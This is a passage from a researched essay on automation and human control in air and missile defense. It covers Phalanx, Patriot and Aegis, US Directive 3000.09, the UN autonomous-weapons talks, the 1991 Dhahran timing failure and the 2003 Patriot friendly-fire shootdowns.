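or, rearranged, when p is greater than B / (B + mA).

If A is Stark's 37 dead and people fail to approve fire in time nine times in ten, automatic mode is better once about 6 percent of qualifying tracks are real missiles, assuming the harmless aircraft is a jet with a crew of two. If it is an airliner with 200 people aboard, the figure rises to about 86 percent. The assumptions are crude and real crews don't know p, but the result explains why no single setting is safest in every situation. The same gun should probably be in automatic mode during an attack far out at sea, but not near an airport.

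### US policy on autonomous weapons

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. It defines a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can select and attack targets without further operator input. Phalanx in automatic mode fits the definition even though a sailor can override it. Patriot in semi-automatic mode is "semi-autonomous" because an operator still decides which targets to engage. A weapon that has both kinds of mode counts as autonomous when the Pentagon decides which approvals it needs.

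Most autonomous weapons need a senior review. Three top officials, including the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve the weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. The directive exempts several categories, one of which could have been written with Phalanx in mind. To qualify, a system has to meet all of these conditions:

- An operator supervises it and can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".
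- It selects and engages materiel, meaning equipment.
- It provides local defense for an installation with personnel, or for a ship, vehicle or aircraft with people on board.
- It is there to intercept a time-critical attack or a saturation attack, one with more weapons at once than the defense can handle.

The exemption covers only the senior review. An exempt system must still go through realistic testing and a legal review, and its designers must allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It must finish its engagements within a time and area consistent with what the commander intended, and if it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator. Officials should document why it qualifies for the exemption. Commanders may not use it in another way without going back for approval.

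That last rule matters because the exemption depends on how a weapon is used. A ship's gun is exempt while it defends the ship against missiles, but the same gun and software would need the full review if someone put them on a robot vehicle and sent it to look for trucks. The exemption has grown since the original 2012 directive, which exempted only the defense of crewed sites and platforms. The 2023 text adds networked defense, where the weapon may be away from the place it protects, and the defense of deployed drones and uncrewed vessels.

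Two of the conditions are weaker than they look. An operator can stop a Phalanx burst, but the 4 to 12 seconds between the first round and impact may not be long enough to find out that they should. The word "materiel" also doesn't settle whether an aircraft with a crew is a permitted target. The directive relies on the Pentagon's general dictionary of military terms to define the word, so a rule that seems to spare people may still permit fire at the aircraft they are in.

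The directive also defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and explicitly not as reaching the lowest possible risk by never engaging. The attack on the Stark makes that hard to dispute in principle. But the directive gives no number for an acceptable level, so the standard depends on who sets it.

The directive doesn't cover autonomous cyber capabilities or any autonomous system that isn't a weapon. An AI service that defended computer networks at machine speed, which is probably the closest existing thing to the defenses Drexler has in mind, would not have to meet any of these conditions.

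### The pending revision

The 2023 text was still in force in June 2026, when President Trump signed national security memorandum NSPM-11. The memorandum ordered an update to the text within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September. As of early December, the January 2023 version still appears to be the latest public one.

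Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the revision a week after the memorandum. Gallego (2026) warned that a rapid update could put American and allied troops at risk, and asked what would offset that risk if the Pentagon compressed testing or curtailed the judgment of commanders and operators. CSIS, a Washington research institute, wants the definition widened to include the software that picks targets and assigns weapons to them, as well as the drone or missile that does the damage. Aegis is an old example, because the decision to engage takes shape in the ship's combat system and the missile only carries it out.

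Confused terminology makes the debate harder to follow. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* says people routinely conflate "semi-autonomous" with "operator-supervised" weapons. The first kind holds fire by default, while the second fires by default. The Pentagon added to the confusion in a statement quoted by NOTUS, which described the directive as maintaining that "a human operator has always been in the loop". The directive contains no such rule, and its exemption for local defense covers weapons that fire with nobody in the loop.

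Meanwhile, officials are under pressure to approve the use of counter-drone weapons. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports on a memo of November 5 in which Hegseth told senior officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use these weapons as a "risk of inaction", and to report it to a central task force. The memo doesn't change any weapon's mode, but an official who refuses a request now leaves a record of having accepted a risk. The attack on the Stark is an argument for keeping such records. But a system that counts only the risks of holding fire will tend to approve firing more often over time.

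### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Since 2024, the treaty's Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (GGE on LAWS) has worked on a "rolling text", a draft that delegates revise from session to session. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) covers any combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks.

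On a plain reading, this includes existing air defenses in their automatic modes. Under the draft, a system still counts even if a person sets the parameters of the target, as a Phalanx operator does with the speed limits, or if it can be used only to destroy objects. But a further clause leaves open "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems". In the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, the chair of the talks listed the inclusion or exclusion of existing defensive systems as one of the controversial points.

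The group adopted its final report by consensus on September 4, 2026, the chair later told a preparatory meeting (United Nations, 2026). The Express Tribune (2026) carried an AFP report that 128 countries had agreed on a text defining the weapons, which was not yet public. According to a separate United Nations transcript, Turkey stated for the record in the September session that it reads the text as allowing autonomous self-protection that people have authorized in advance. That reading would cover a Phalanx in automatic mode.

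The draft may not become law. Support for opening negotiations based on it grew from over 40 states to over 70 in one week in March 2026, according to WILPF, a women's peace organization. Russia and the United States oppose a new binding instrument and argue that existing law is enough, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) calls on states to agree on a negotiating mandate at the treaty's Review Conference, scheduled for November 16–20.

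The case for leaving air defenses out of a treaty, or at least for permitting them, is mostly practical. They shoot mainly at objects rather than people, close to what they protect and for seconds at a time, and crews have no time to deliberate when a missile is incoming. Dozens of countries own them. A treaty that required a person to approve each shot would expose navies to more losses like the Stark's, and many countries would not sign it.

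Bode and Watts (2021) argue the opposite in *Meaning-less Human Control*. They catalogued 28 air defense systems and studied four that had shot down airliners or friendly aircraft. They argue that decades of automation have left operators with a minimal but impossibly complex role, and that militaries have come to accept this as normal without debating it. If diplomats then treat air defense as the unproblematic exception, they write a weak standard of human control into law. Bode and Watts want a treaty to require that operators understand how the system picks targets, including its known weaknesses, understand the situation around them, and be able to question the system's choice in each case.

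A Phalanx crew could meet the first two requirements before an attack but could hardly meet the third during one, so the proposal, taken literally, would rule out the setting that Stark needed. The evidence for the proposal also comes from other kinds of weapons. None of the four systems that Bode and Watts studied in detail is a last-ditch gun, and all four can reach aircraft that are no threat to them. Their objection is much stronger against a Patriot battery under a busy air route than against a gun that covers two miles of sea.

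That is a reason to prefer exemptions based on how a weapon is used, like the one in the American directive, over a clause that excludes "air defense systems" as a type. An exclusion by type would still apply if a government extended the weapon's range, allowed it to fire at new kinds of targets or deployed it in crowded airspace.

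## Missions added to Aegis and Patriot after they were designed

Exempting a whole type of weapon is risky partly because militaries give weapons new jobs. Patriot was designed to shoot down aircraft, but crews now also use it against ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and drones. Aegis was designed to defend ships, and in 2008 a cruiser used it to destroy a satellite. Engineers mostly adapted both by adding software and new interceptors to a system still based on assumptions from its original job.

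### The mode Patriot inherited from Safeguard

The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, reported in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) that Patriot was designed to operate in Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound. Its designers expected batteries to move often to avoid detection and to run for only a few hours at each site.

Patriot's automatic mode grew out of preparations for nuclear war. An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that Patriot's developers had adapted the mode's engagement rules from Safeguard, the first American defense against ballistic missiles to enter operation. Safeguard was built to stop nuclear warheads at the edge of space, and its computer ran the rest of the battle once someone gave it permission to start.

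Hawley considers that a reasonable choice for Safeguard. Hardly anything friendly flies at the edge of space, and a commander facing nuclear warheads will accept a high risk of shooting at the wrong object. If the comparison of lives for the Stark were applied to Safeguard, A would be the population of a city and B would be close to zero, so automatic fire would be better even if very few tracks were real.

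Patriot works at much lower altitudes, among friendly jets and airliners, where a computer is far more likely to misjudge what a track is or whose it is. Hawley calls the inherited rules "brittle", meaning they handle unusual or ambiguous cases unreliably. Some in the Army wanted automatic mode to be the normal way to operate Patriot, but studies Hawley worked on before 1984 found it unsuitable against ordinary aircraft. The Army kept the mode anyway, partly because it was already available and might be useful in some Cold War emergencies. The early rule against using it was only in the guidance, so the Army could lift it without changing the system itself.

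Crews first used Patriot against Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. Semi-automatic mode was too slow because a Scud flies at about five times the speed of sound, far above the speeds in the original design. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, but no shootdowns. He thinks apparent success made the Army complacent. In 1992 he wrote an unpublished paper warning about the automatic mode, eleven years before Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft.

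### The Dhahran failure

On February 25, 1991, a Scud hit an Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. Alpha Battery, the Patriot unit protecting the nearby air base, was running but never fired. GAO traced the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

When the radar detected something that looked like a Scud, the computer predicted where the object would be a moment later. It then processed echoes only from the range gate, a small region around that point. If an object appeared inside the gate, the system confirmed the track. The prediction depended on the Scud's speed and the time since the last detection, so an error in the time made the predicted position wrong.

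The system's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the program multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 never ends, much as one third never ends in decimal, and the computer's 24-bit registers cut it short. The computer scientist Robert Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, calculates that the stored value was too small by a factor of 2⁻²⁰, or about one part in a million. After 100 hours (360,000 seconds) the converted time was therefore short by

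360,000 × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.3433 seconds.

GAO's figures show how the error grew:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (meters) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Officials told GAO that Patriot could not track a Scud once the range gate had shifted by 50 percent, which happened after about 20 hours of continuous operation. Alpha Battery had been running for more than 100 hours, so its gate had shifted about five times as far. The distances in the table correspond to a Scud moving at 2,000 meters a second. At the 3,750 miles an hour that GAO gives elsewhere, the final shift would be about 575 meters, which is still enough to make the radar search the wrong place.

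Rounding alone doesn't explain the failure, as Skeel points out. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses. If T₁ and T₂ are the true times of the pulses and ε is 2⁻²⁰, the old conversion gives an elapsed time of

T₂(1 − ε) − T₁(1 − ε) = (T₂ − T₁)(1 − ε).

For pulses a second apart, that is wrong by a millionth of a second, during which a Scud moves about two millimeters.

Skeel found that the trouble came from an improvement. Programmers had added a more accurate conversion routine to cope with fast ballistic missiles. About half a dozen places in the program needed it, but they did not insert it in all of them. The computer ended up subtracting a less accurate time from a more accurate one:

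T₂ − T₁(1 − ε) = (T₂ − T₁) + εT₁.

The extra term, εT₁, grows while the system stays on. The older program had a small error everywhere, which did no harm, but the upgrade for the new mission corrected it in only some places.

The original way of operating would also have hidden the fault. Restarting the system reset its clock to zero, and a battery that moved every few hours would have restarted often. In the Gulf, batteries stayed in fixed positions to defend bases and cities, and some ran for days. Frequent moves had in effect limited how long the software ran, but nobody had documented that limit.

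The Army had some warning. American commanders had decided against attaching data recorders to their Patriots because they feared the recorders could cause an unexpected shutdown, but Israeli commanders used them. On February 11, the Patriot project office received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted 20 percent after eight hours. At that rate, it would shift 50 percent after 20 hours, but officials did not use the data to work out when the system would fail. They assumed that other crews weren't running their Patriots for eight hours at a time.

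The office released corrected software on February 16. Five days later it sent a message that warned users about "very long run times" but gave no figure. A crew that knew the figure could have restarted the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds. The new software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack.

Even with a working clock, Patriot might not have saved the soldiers, since Skeel notes serious doubts about whether it could hit Scuds at all. Requiring a person's approval wouldn't have helped, because the system had no confirmed track for anyone to approve.

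### How reasonable upgrades add up

During the Gulf War, the Army modified Patriot's software six times to adapt it to Scuds and desert conditions. Leaving the software unchanged would have been hard to justify, but each change altered part of the system while other parts still reflected the old task.

The job of Patriot's crews also changed "by degrees," according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007). MANPRINT is the Army's program for fitting systems to the people who use them. Hawley argues that over 25 years the crews went from controlling engagements to supervising a machine that controlled them. No single upgrade was large enough to make anyone redesign the job.

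The program's reviewers kept focusing on controls, display symbols and users' opinions, as if crews still ran the system by hand. Operational tests had shown the software sometimes misclassified tracks. Developers assumed operators would make up for this, but never tested the assumption. Officials commonly dismissed human performance problems as isolated training issues to fix later, and then mostly didn't fix them.

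Hawley was assessing a community that had ignored his warnings, so he may be harder on it than an outsider would be. But GAO's account of Dhahran, which is independent of his, also describes officials who relied on an untested assumption about how crews used the system.

Since 1991 the Army had used Patriot mainly against ballistic missiles, but by 2007 planners expected crews to face aircraft, cruise missiles and several kinds of drones as well. Cruise missiles had nominally been among Patriot's original targets.

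Each new kind of target adds ways to confuse one object with another. Two kinds form one pair that the system could mix up, while five (aircraft, ballistic missiles, cruise missiles, anti-radiation missiles and drones) form ten. Many of these pairs are easy to tell apart, but the rules for a new kind of target can still affect how the system classifies an old one.

Even the upgrade meant to correct the problems of 2003 partly repeated the pattern. The Army had accepted that two people in a van could no longer run engagements on their own, so it tested new software together with a larger battalion command post, similar in concept to the combat information center on an Aegis cruiser. But training fell behind, and the test produced mistaken engagements much like the earlier ones. The Army's evaluators concluded that the new software required more of operators than the existing training standard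 prepared them for.

### Aegis beyond the fleet

Aegis has changed at least as much as Patriot. Its original targets in the 1970s did not include ballistic missiles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Aegis Ballistic Missile Defense (BMD) Program* (2025). The Navy can prepare an Aegis ship for ballistic missile defense by changing its computers and software and loading different interceptors. Defense Industry Daily's *Serious Dollars for AEGIS Ballistic Missile Defense (BMD)* puts the cost of an early version at $10 million to $15 million a ship, much less than a new ship costs. Six American ships could engage ballistic missiles in March 2007, and the Missile Defense Agency planned for 56 by the end of fiscal 2025.

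The main interceptor for this work, the SM-3, destroys its target by colliding with it. On February 20, 2008, the cruiser USS Lake Erie used an SM-3 to destroy a failed American spy satellite about 247 kilometers above the Pacific. The Navy had modified both the missile and the ship's software. An object in orbit at that height moves at about 7.8 kilometers a second, more than four times the speed of a ballistic missile with a range of 300 kilometers.

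US officials said they wanted to stop the satellite's tank of toxic hydrazine fuel from reaching the ground. Critics suspected the shot was a demonstration of an anti-satellite weapon, a year after China had tested one. Officials described the changes to Aegis as a one-time modification, but the shot showed that a few weeks of engineering could add satellites to the targets Aegis could hit. Human authorization became stricter in this case, because the decision went up to the president and the secretary of defense. There was time for this because a satellite's orbit can be predicted days ahead.

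The limit on space has also loosened. A feature called Engage-on-Remote lets a ship use tracking data from radars elsewhere. The agency's director told Congress in 2020 that this gives seven times the coverage of a ship working alone. But the ship's decision to fire then depends on another sensor's track, and an error in that track could lead the ship to launch at something its own radar has never detected.

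The newest targets are hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can maneuver instead of keeping to the ballistic path that makes other missiles easy to recognize. In March 2025 the destroyer USS Pinckney used the latest Aegis software to detect and track such a target, but only simulated firing an interceptor.

### The case for adapting old systems

Defenders of these upgrades reply that Aegis and Patriot are still useful because they were adapted. In *Science and Technology Issues of Early Intercept Ballistic Missile Defense Feasibility* (Fallon and Lyles, 2011), a Defense Science Board task force judged existing Aegis ships and their interceptors well suited as the foundation of regional missile defense, including Europe's. It warned, however, that the ships' radar needed much more range and that interceptors had to be able to tell a warhead from decoys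 and debris.

Aegis first used the SM-3 in combat in April 2024, about 41 years after the system first went to sea. The destroyers Arleigh Burke and Carney fired between four and seven SM-3s at Iranian ballistic missiles heading for Israel, according to a press report quoted by the Congressional Research Service. The Navy also plans to put Patriot's newest interceptors on some ships, partly to counter hypersonic weapons.

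Hawley accepts much of this argument. He doesn't oppose highly automated defenses, and he thinks a saturation attack by ballistic missiles clearly requires them because it could overwhelm people trying to approve or closely check each engagement. Building a separate system for each threat would also take years, and each new system would start with no combat record.

The defenders are right about the hardware, but they don't address Hawley's criticism that crews, tests and assumptions don't keep up with upgrades. The Army could have kept Patriot's new mission and still asked which of the system's original limits no longer held. If engineers had listed "runs for a few hours at one site" as a condition for accurate tracking, someone would have had a reason to check that condition before the batteries went to Saudi Arabia.

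### Golden Dome

The United States now plans to give its existing defenses another mission, protecting the whole country. President Trump ordered a national missile defense in January 2025 and later named it Golden Dome. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, described two stages in September 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The first, due by 2028, would link existing systems to stop an attack by a smaller hostile state or a surprise strike on the country's leaders. The second, due by 2035, would add new technology.

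Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates $1.2 trillion over twenty years for a system that roughly meets the order's requirements. The two figures cover different designs, and the Pentagon has refused to brief CBO on its own design. CBO's version includes four land-based Aegis sites in the continental United States and 35 regional sectors, according to the Washington Examiner's *Golden Dome estimated to cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years*.

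Golden Dome may not get all the money or missiles it needs. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* that a Republican-led Senate committee sharply cut the request in November. Army Times (2026) reports that CBO also warns of delays while the military replaces Patriot and other interceptors sent to the war on Iran. Even so, planners are already considering further uses, and Aviation Week's *Wider Roles Eyed For Golden Dome Command And Control* reports that the command system could spread to American forces overseas.

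Defending American cities would put weapons under some of the world's busiest air routes, using rules written for other places. The most expensive part of CBO's design, a fleet of 7,800 interceptors in orbit, raises a different problem. The interceptors are meant to hit long-range missiles while the missiles' motors are still burning, which lasts roughly three to five minutes.

Hawley cites a law from the late 1980s that barred agencies from developing command systems that could start such an attack "except by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". Detecting the launch and flying an interceptor to the missile would take much of the available time. Someone could probably still authorize the defense to begin, as Safeguard's commanders would have done, but would have little chance to check each target.

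## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot was designed to shoot down aircraft, but the batteries used in the invasion of Iraq in March 2003 had no assigned role against them, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon. Their job was to stop ballistic missiles, and they could also engage anti-radiation missiles in self-defense. In the first two weeks of the war, they nevertheless shot down two allied jets, killing three airmen. Between the shootdowns, an American pilot attacked a Patriot radar.

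No Iraqi aircraft flew during the war, so every jet in the sky was friendly. In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, Philip Coyle, a former head of the Pentagon's operational testing, asked, "Why were the Patriots even shooting at aircraft?" As far as the inquiries could establish, the crews thought they were shooting at missiles.

### Warnings before the invasion

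*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) describes what a Texas television crew saw while living with a Patriot battalion in Kuwait in the weeks before the war. Friendly aircraft sometimes appeared on the radar screens as ballistic missiles. More often the screens showed tracks where there was nothing at all. Once, an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst into the operations center shouting "Don't shoot!", and soldiers told the reporters that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18.

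The battalion wrote daily reports about the problem. Raytheon's trainer on site couldn't make the system reproduce the false tracks, so crews couldn't practice telling them from real ones. A battery in Jordan had already experienced the same problem, but according to an internal Army briefing quoted by Riggs, nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

### The Tornado

The Royal Air Force Tornado ZG710 was the second of a pair returning from a mission over Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A Patriot missile hit it at 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23, killing the pilot and navigator instantly. That was 11:48 p.m. on March 22 in Greenwich time, so some sources give March 22 and others March 23. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) gives March 24, which doesn't match the date in either time zone.

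The Ministry of Defence summary of the RAF inquiry gives the fullest public account. The Tornado had just begun its descent, at 17,938 feet (about 5,500 meters). The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared indicating an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an IFF challenge and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

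The criteria behind that symbol were broad because programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world. The RAF board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, suggests they were probably kept broad because the Army sends Patriot units all over the world, and the same software has to identify whatever threats they face.

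The computer classified the track as a missile partly because there was no IFF reply, and the board concluded that an encrypted reply would have prevented the classification. The crew then saw a missile symbol and no IFF reply, but these weren't independent pieces of evidence because the missing reply had helped produce the symbol.

Coalition aircraft used an encrypted form of IFF, Mode 4, and an unencrypted one, Mode 1. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery. The board thought this might have made it harder to get the codes. The missing equipment also left the crew without the wider picture of the airspace, which would probably have helped them recognize a friendly aircraft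 with a failed transponder. As McCarthy points out, the battery relied on a single source of identification.

That source failed on the aircraft. Ground crew had checked the Tornado's Mode 4 before the engines started, and the navigator checked the switches in flight, but the board found no firm evidence that the transponder responded to any challenge during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. If the failure disabled the whole transponder, loading the Mode 1 codes wouldn't have saved the aircraft, although the board still counted their absence as a contributing factor.

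The Tornado would probably have survived if the Patriot crew had waited. The board found that the jet's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. At an assumed 250 meters a second, a jet covers 15 kilometers in a minute, and one heading for a runway has to turn or level off at some point. But Patriot crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Waiting was also risky, since a real anti-radiation missile would have kept coming.

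Accounts differ on the battery's mode. Scharre writes that it was semi-automatic and that an operator accepted the computer's wrong identification. Hawley attributes both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode. The British account, in which the crew decides and then launches, fits Scharre's version better.

Accounts of the Tornado's route also differ. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, which Government Executive published before the inquiries finished, carried a report that the jet had missed the zone set aside for friendly aircraft. The RAF board found that the jet had followed the published speed and height procedures. Those procedures did not account for where the Patriot batteries stood or where their missiles could reach.

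### The F-16

On Monday, March 24, a US Air Force F-16 fired at a Patriot battery about 30 miles south of the Iraqi city of Najaf. The date comes from a US Central Command statement issued the next day, which Fox News carried in *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. Some accounts put the attack one day after the Tornado's loss and others two, because they date that loss differently.

The pilot acted on an alert that a radar had targeted the jet. According to a press article reprinted in the AI Incident Database, he assumed that it was an enemy radar and attacked. He fired an anti-radiation missile, the type of weapon the other Patriot crew thought it had seen two nights earlier by the Greenwich calendar. The missile damaged the battery's radar and hurt nobody. Riggs, who was there, saw his whole field of vision turn white and thought the Iraqis were firing mortars.

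The pilot who fired on the American radar was relying on a proxy, as the Patriot software does. A radar locking onto an American jet over Iraq would normally be Iraqi, but that was a poor assumption because Patriots were locking onto American jets too. An article on the website Trench Art, drawing on Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air war, quotes one F-16 pilot as saying that Patriot crews "were locking us up on a regular basis". The Air Force maintained that the pilot hadn't known the radar was American. Other airmen were less apologetic, and one said there was now one fewer radar to target them.

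It isn't clear how close the battery came to shooting. The Los Angeles Times reported that it had locked on in preparation for firing. Government Executive reported that the crew had left the system running automatically while they took cover, and that it misidentified the F-16 as an enemy. An unnamed defense official, quoted in Dawn's *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003), instead attributed the lack of injuries to the radar standing some distance from the rest of the battery. If the crew had left the console, nobody was supervising a battery that was supposed to be under supervisory control. But Government Executive gives no source for that claim, and the Defense Science Board's public summary has only one sentence on the incident.

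### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders had improvised a safeguard by keeping launchers on standby while the software stayed in automatic mode. This arrangement was in use on April 2, when Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a Navy F/A-18C back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. His route passed near Karbala, where Patriots were protecting the Army's 3rd Infantry Division.

In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, the officer running the battle at the battalion's command post, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries under him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. He either didn't know they were in that mode or forgot it in the rush.

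The interceptor was a PAC-3, which destroys its target by hitting it and switches to its own seeker for the final approach. The seeker looked for a missile, found none and picked up the F/A-18 instead. White radioed that he had seen two launches, and he tried to evade. His father said the missiles reached the jet in less than ten seconds, according to a May 2003 news report reprinted on the memorial page *Nathan Dennis White* (2004).

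The standby arrangement failed because of where it interrupted the process. An automatic launch required three conditions:

- a track that met the firing criteria,
- software in automatic mode,
- a launcher that was ready.

Standby removed only the last of these conditions, a ready launcher. Once the false track appeared, the other two held, so making a launcher ready had the same effect as pressing a fire button, although it sounded like a precaution. In semi-automatic mode, someone would still have had to approve engaging that particular track, which nobody does merely to prepare.

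The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that, in US Central Command's summary, one battery mistook the jet itself for a missile, with no false track involved. The battery told the command center, which designated the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was aimed at it. The operators became "increasingly confident" because their reports agreed.

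The two batteries' agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed, because they used the same kind of radar and software, and whatever caused an error in one could easily cause the same error in the other. This may have been a common-mode failure, which Scharre describes in writing about nuclear plants as a single event that disables several systems that look independent.

In the Post's version, the command center ordered two missiles launched, which would make the shot deliberate. But according to the summary quoted in NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a rewritten copy of a report from the same week, the center ordered the battery "to launch status", which violated proper procedures. That wording is closer to Hawley's account of an order to get ready. Riggs, relying on unnamed sources, also says that an order to bring up the launchers led to an automatic launch.

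It is harder to establish whether the track was the jet or a phantom, and even Hawley's publications differ. In his 2007 report, the system misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, while in his 2017 account the seeker found the jet by chance. The difference affects what could have prevented the shot. Riggs reports that one more page on the display would have shown the crew whether the target was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft. That would have exposed a misclassified jet but might not have exposed a phantom, which could have appeared to move at a missile's speed.

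White's transponder may not have helped in either case. According to the May 2003 news report, Patriot doesn't look for an IFF signal from a target identified as a missile, because missiles don't carry transponders. But the battery that shot down the Tornado did send an IFF challenge, even though it had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile. If the report is right, it probably applies only to ballistic missiles.

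Recorded data might have resolved the question. Riggs found that none of the battalion's data recorders was working and that soldiers had often complained about breakdowns and a shortage of spares. American Patriots had also gone without recorders in the 1991 Gulf War.

Riggs's sources also describe two cases in which crews chose not to fire. About 100 miles to the south, the symbol for the other F/A-18 in White's flight changed from unknown to ballistic missile on Alpha Battery's screen. The officers had orders to launch, but they had more time than the crew near Karbala, and they waited to examine the flight data. The next day, the battery that had shot White down was out of contact with the command post when its screen showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. Its officers had authority to fire but held fire because they no longer trusted the display. The sources believed those tracks,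 too, were friendly aircraft.

### What the inquiries concluded

The American and British investigations of the Tornado shootdown agreed on most of the facts but emphasized different ones. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) summarizes the Central Command investigation, which attributed the misidentification to a failure of the jet's transponder. The investigators found no negligence and concluded that the Patriot crew had fired in accordance with existing procedures and rules of engagement.

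The RAF board accepted that the Patriot crew had followed the rules, but it found fault with the rules themselves. It listed the Tornado's transponder as a contributing factor, along with Patriot's classification criteria, self-defense rules, firing doctrine and training, the battery's isolation, its IFF procedures, the planning of air routes, and misleading instructions for aircrew flying without IFF. The head of RAF Strike Command asked for a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure and an IFF check with a control authority after each takeoff. If the Tornado's transponder failed early in the mission, this check would probably have caught the fault hours before the aircraft returned.

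Central Command took more than twenty months to publish its findings on the F/A-18, and its summary didn't explain why the operators had mistaken a jet for a much faster missile. A spokeswoman told the Post that no disciplinary action was warranted. Hawley reports that an Army board had recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for failing to stop the engagement after launch. Both accounts can be true, since a command may reject a board's recommendation. Hawley thought the reprimand was unfair and a product of hindsight, and he is probably right if the missiles were in the air for less than ten seconds.

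The Defense Science Board reviewed the whole campaign and found three shortfalls. Mode 4 had performed "very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air defense systems also shared data much less well than people assumed, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation was designed for heavy missile attacks and poorly suited to a war with few missiles and tens of thousands of friendly flights.

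The same report called Patriot's missile defense "a substantial success". The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Other sensors confirmed eight of the intercepts, the ninth probably succeeded, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. The board acknowledged that these missiles were fairly slow and, unlike the Scuds of 1991, did not break up in flight.

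The nine missiles that Patriots engaged were also a selected group. The Arms Control Association counted 14 other Iraqi missiles that Patriots did not engage. Four were out of range and one exploded soon after launch. There was no official explanation for the remaining nine, although at least three may have been on harmless paths. Patriots shot down no cruise missiles. The board's verdict still seems fair for the task the board assessed, which was defending particular areas from ballistic missiles. But American units made only eleven engagements in the war, and two hit friendly aircraft.

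*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, looks for causes much earlier than the inquiries did. It argues that the Pentagon usually buys software in a fixed sequence of requirements, design, development and testing, and that operators give their views only at the end, when changes are expensive. This fits the broad missile criteria and the all-or-none automatic mode, both in place long before the war. It explains less about why the communications equipment hadn't arrived or why nobody had loaded the codes.

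### Which limits held

| Limit | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted targets | Failed: the computer labeled an aircraft as a missile | Failed: the target was a mislabeled jet or did not exist |
| Space | Held for the weapon, but planners had not routed aircraft around the batteries | Held for the weapon, but flight routes did not protect the jet |
| Time | Never in place | Never in place |
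| Ammunition | Held, with no effect | Held, with no effect |
| Human authority | Held in form: the crew decided on false information | Failed: an order to prepare caused a launch |
| IFF | Failed on the aircraft; Mode 1 never in place at the battery | Probably never in place for a track classed as a ballistic missile |
| Shared air picture | Never in place at the battery | Failed: it spread the error |
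| Launchers on standby | Not yet in use | Failed |

Patriot's limit on permitted targets was about as strict as such a rule can be, because its orders in effect excluded every aircraft. But the software could apply the rule only to its own classifications. A jet it classified as a missile was a permitted target, so a stricter rule would not have protected either aircraft.

The self-defense exception increased the danger to the Tornado because it let a battery crew fire on its own judgment with almost no outside information about the airspace.

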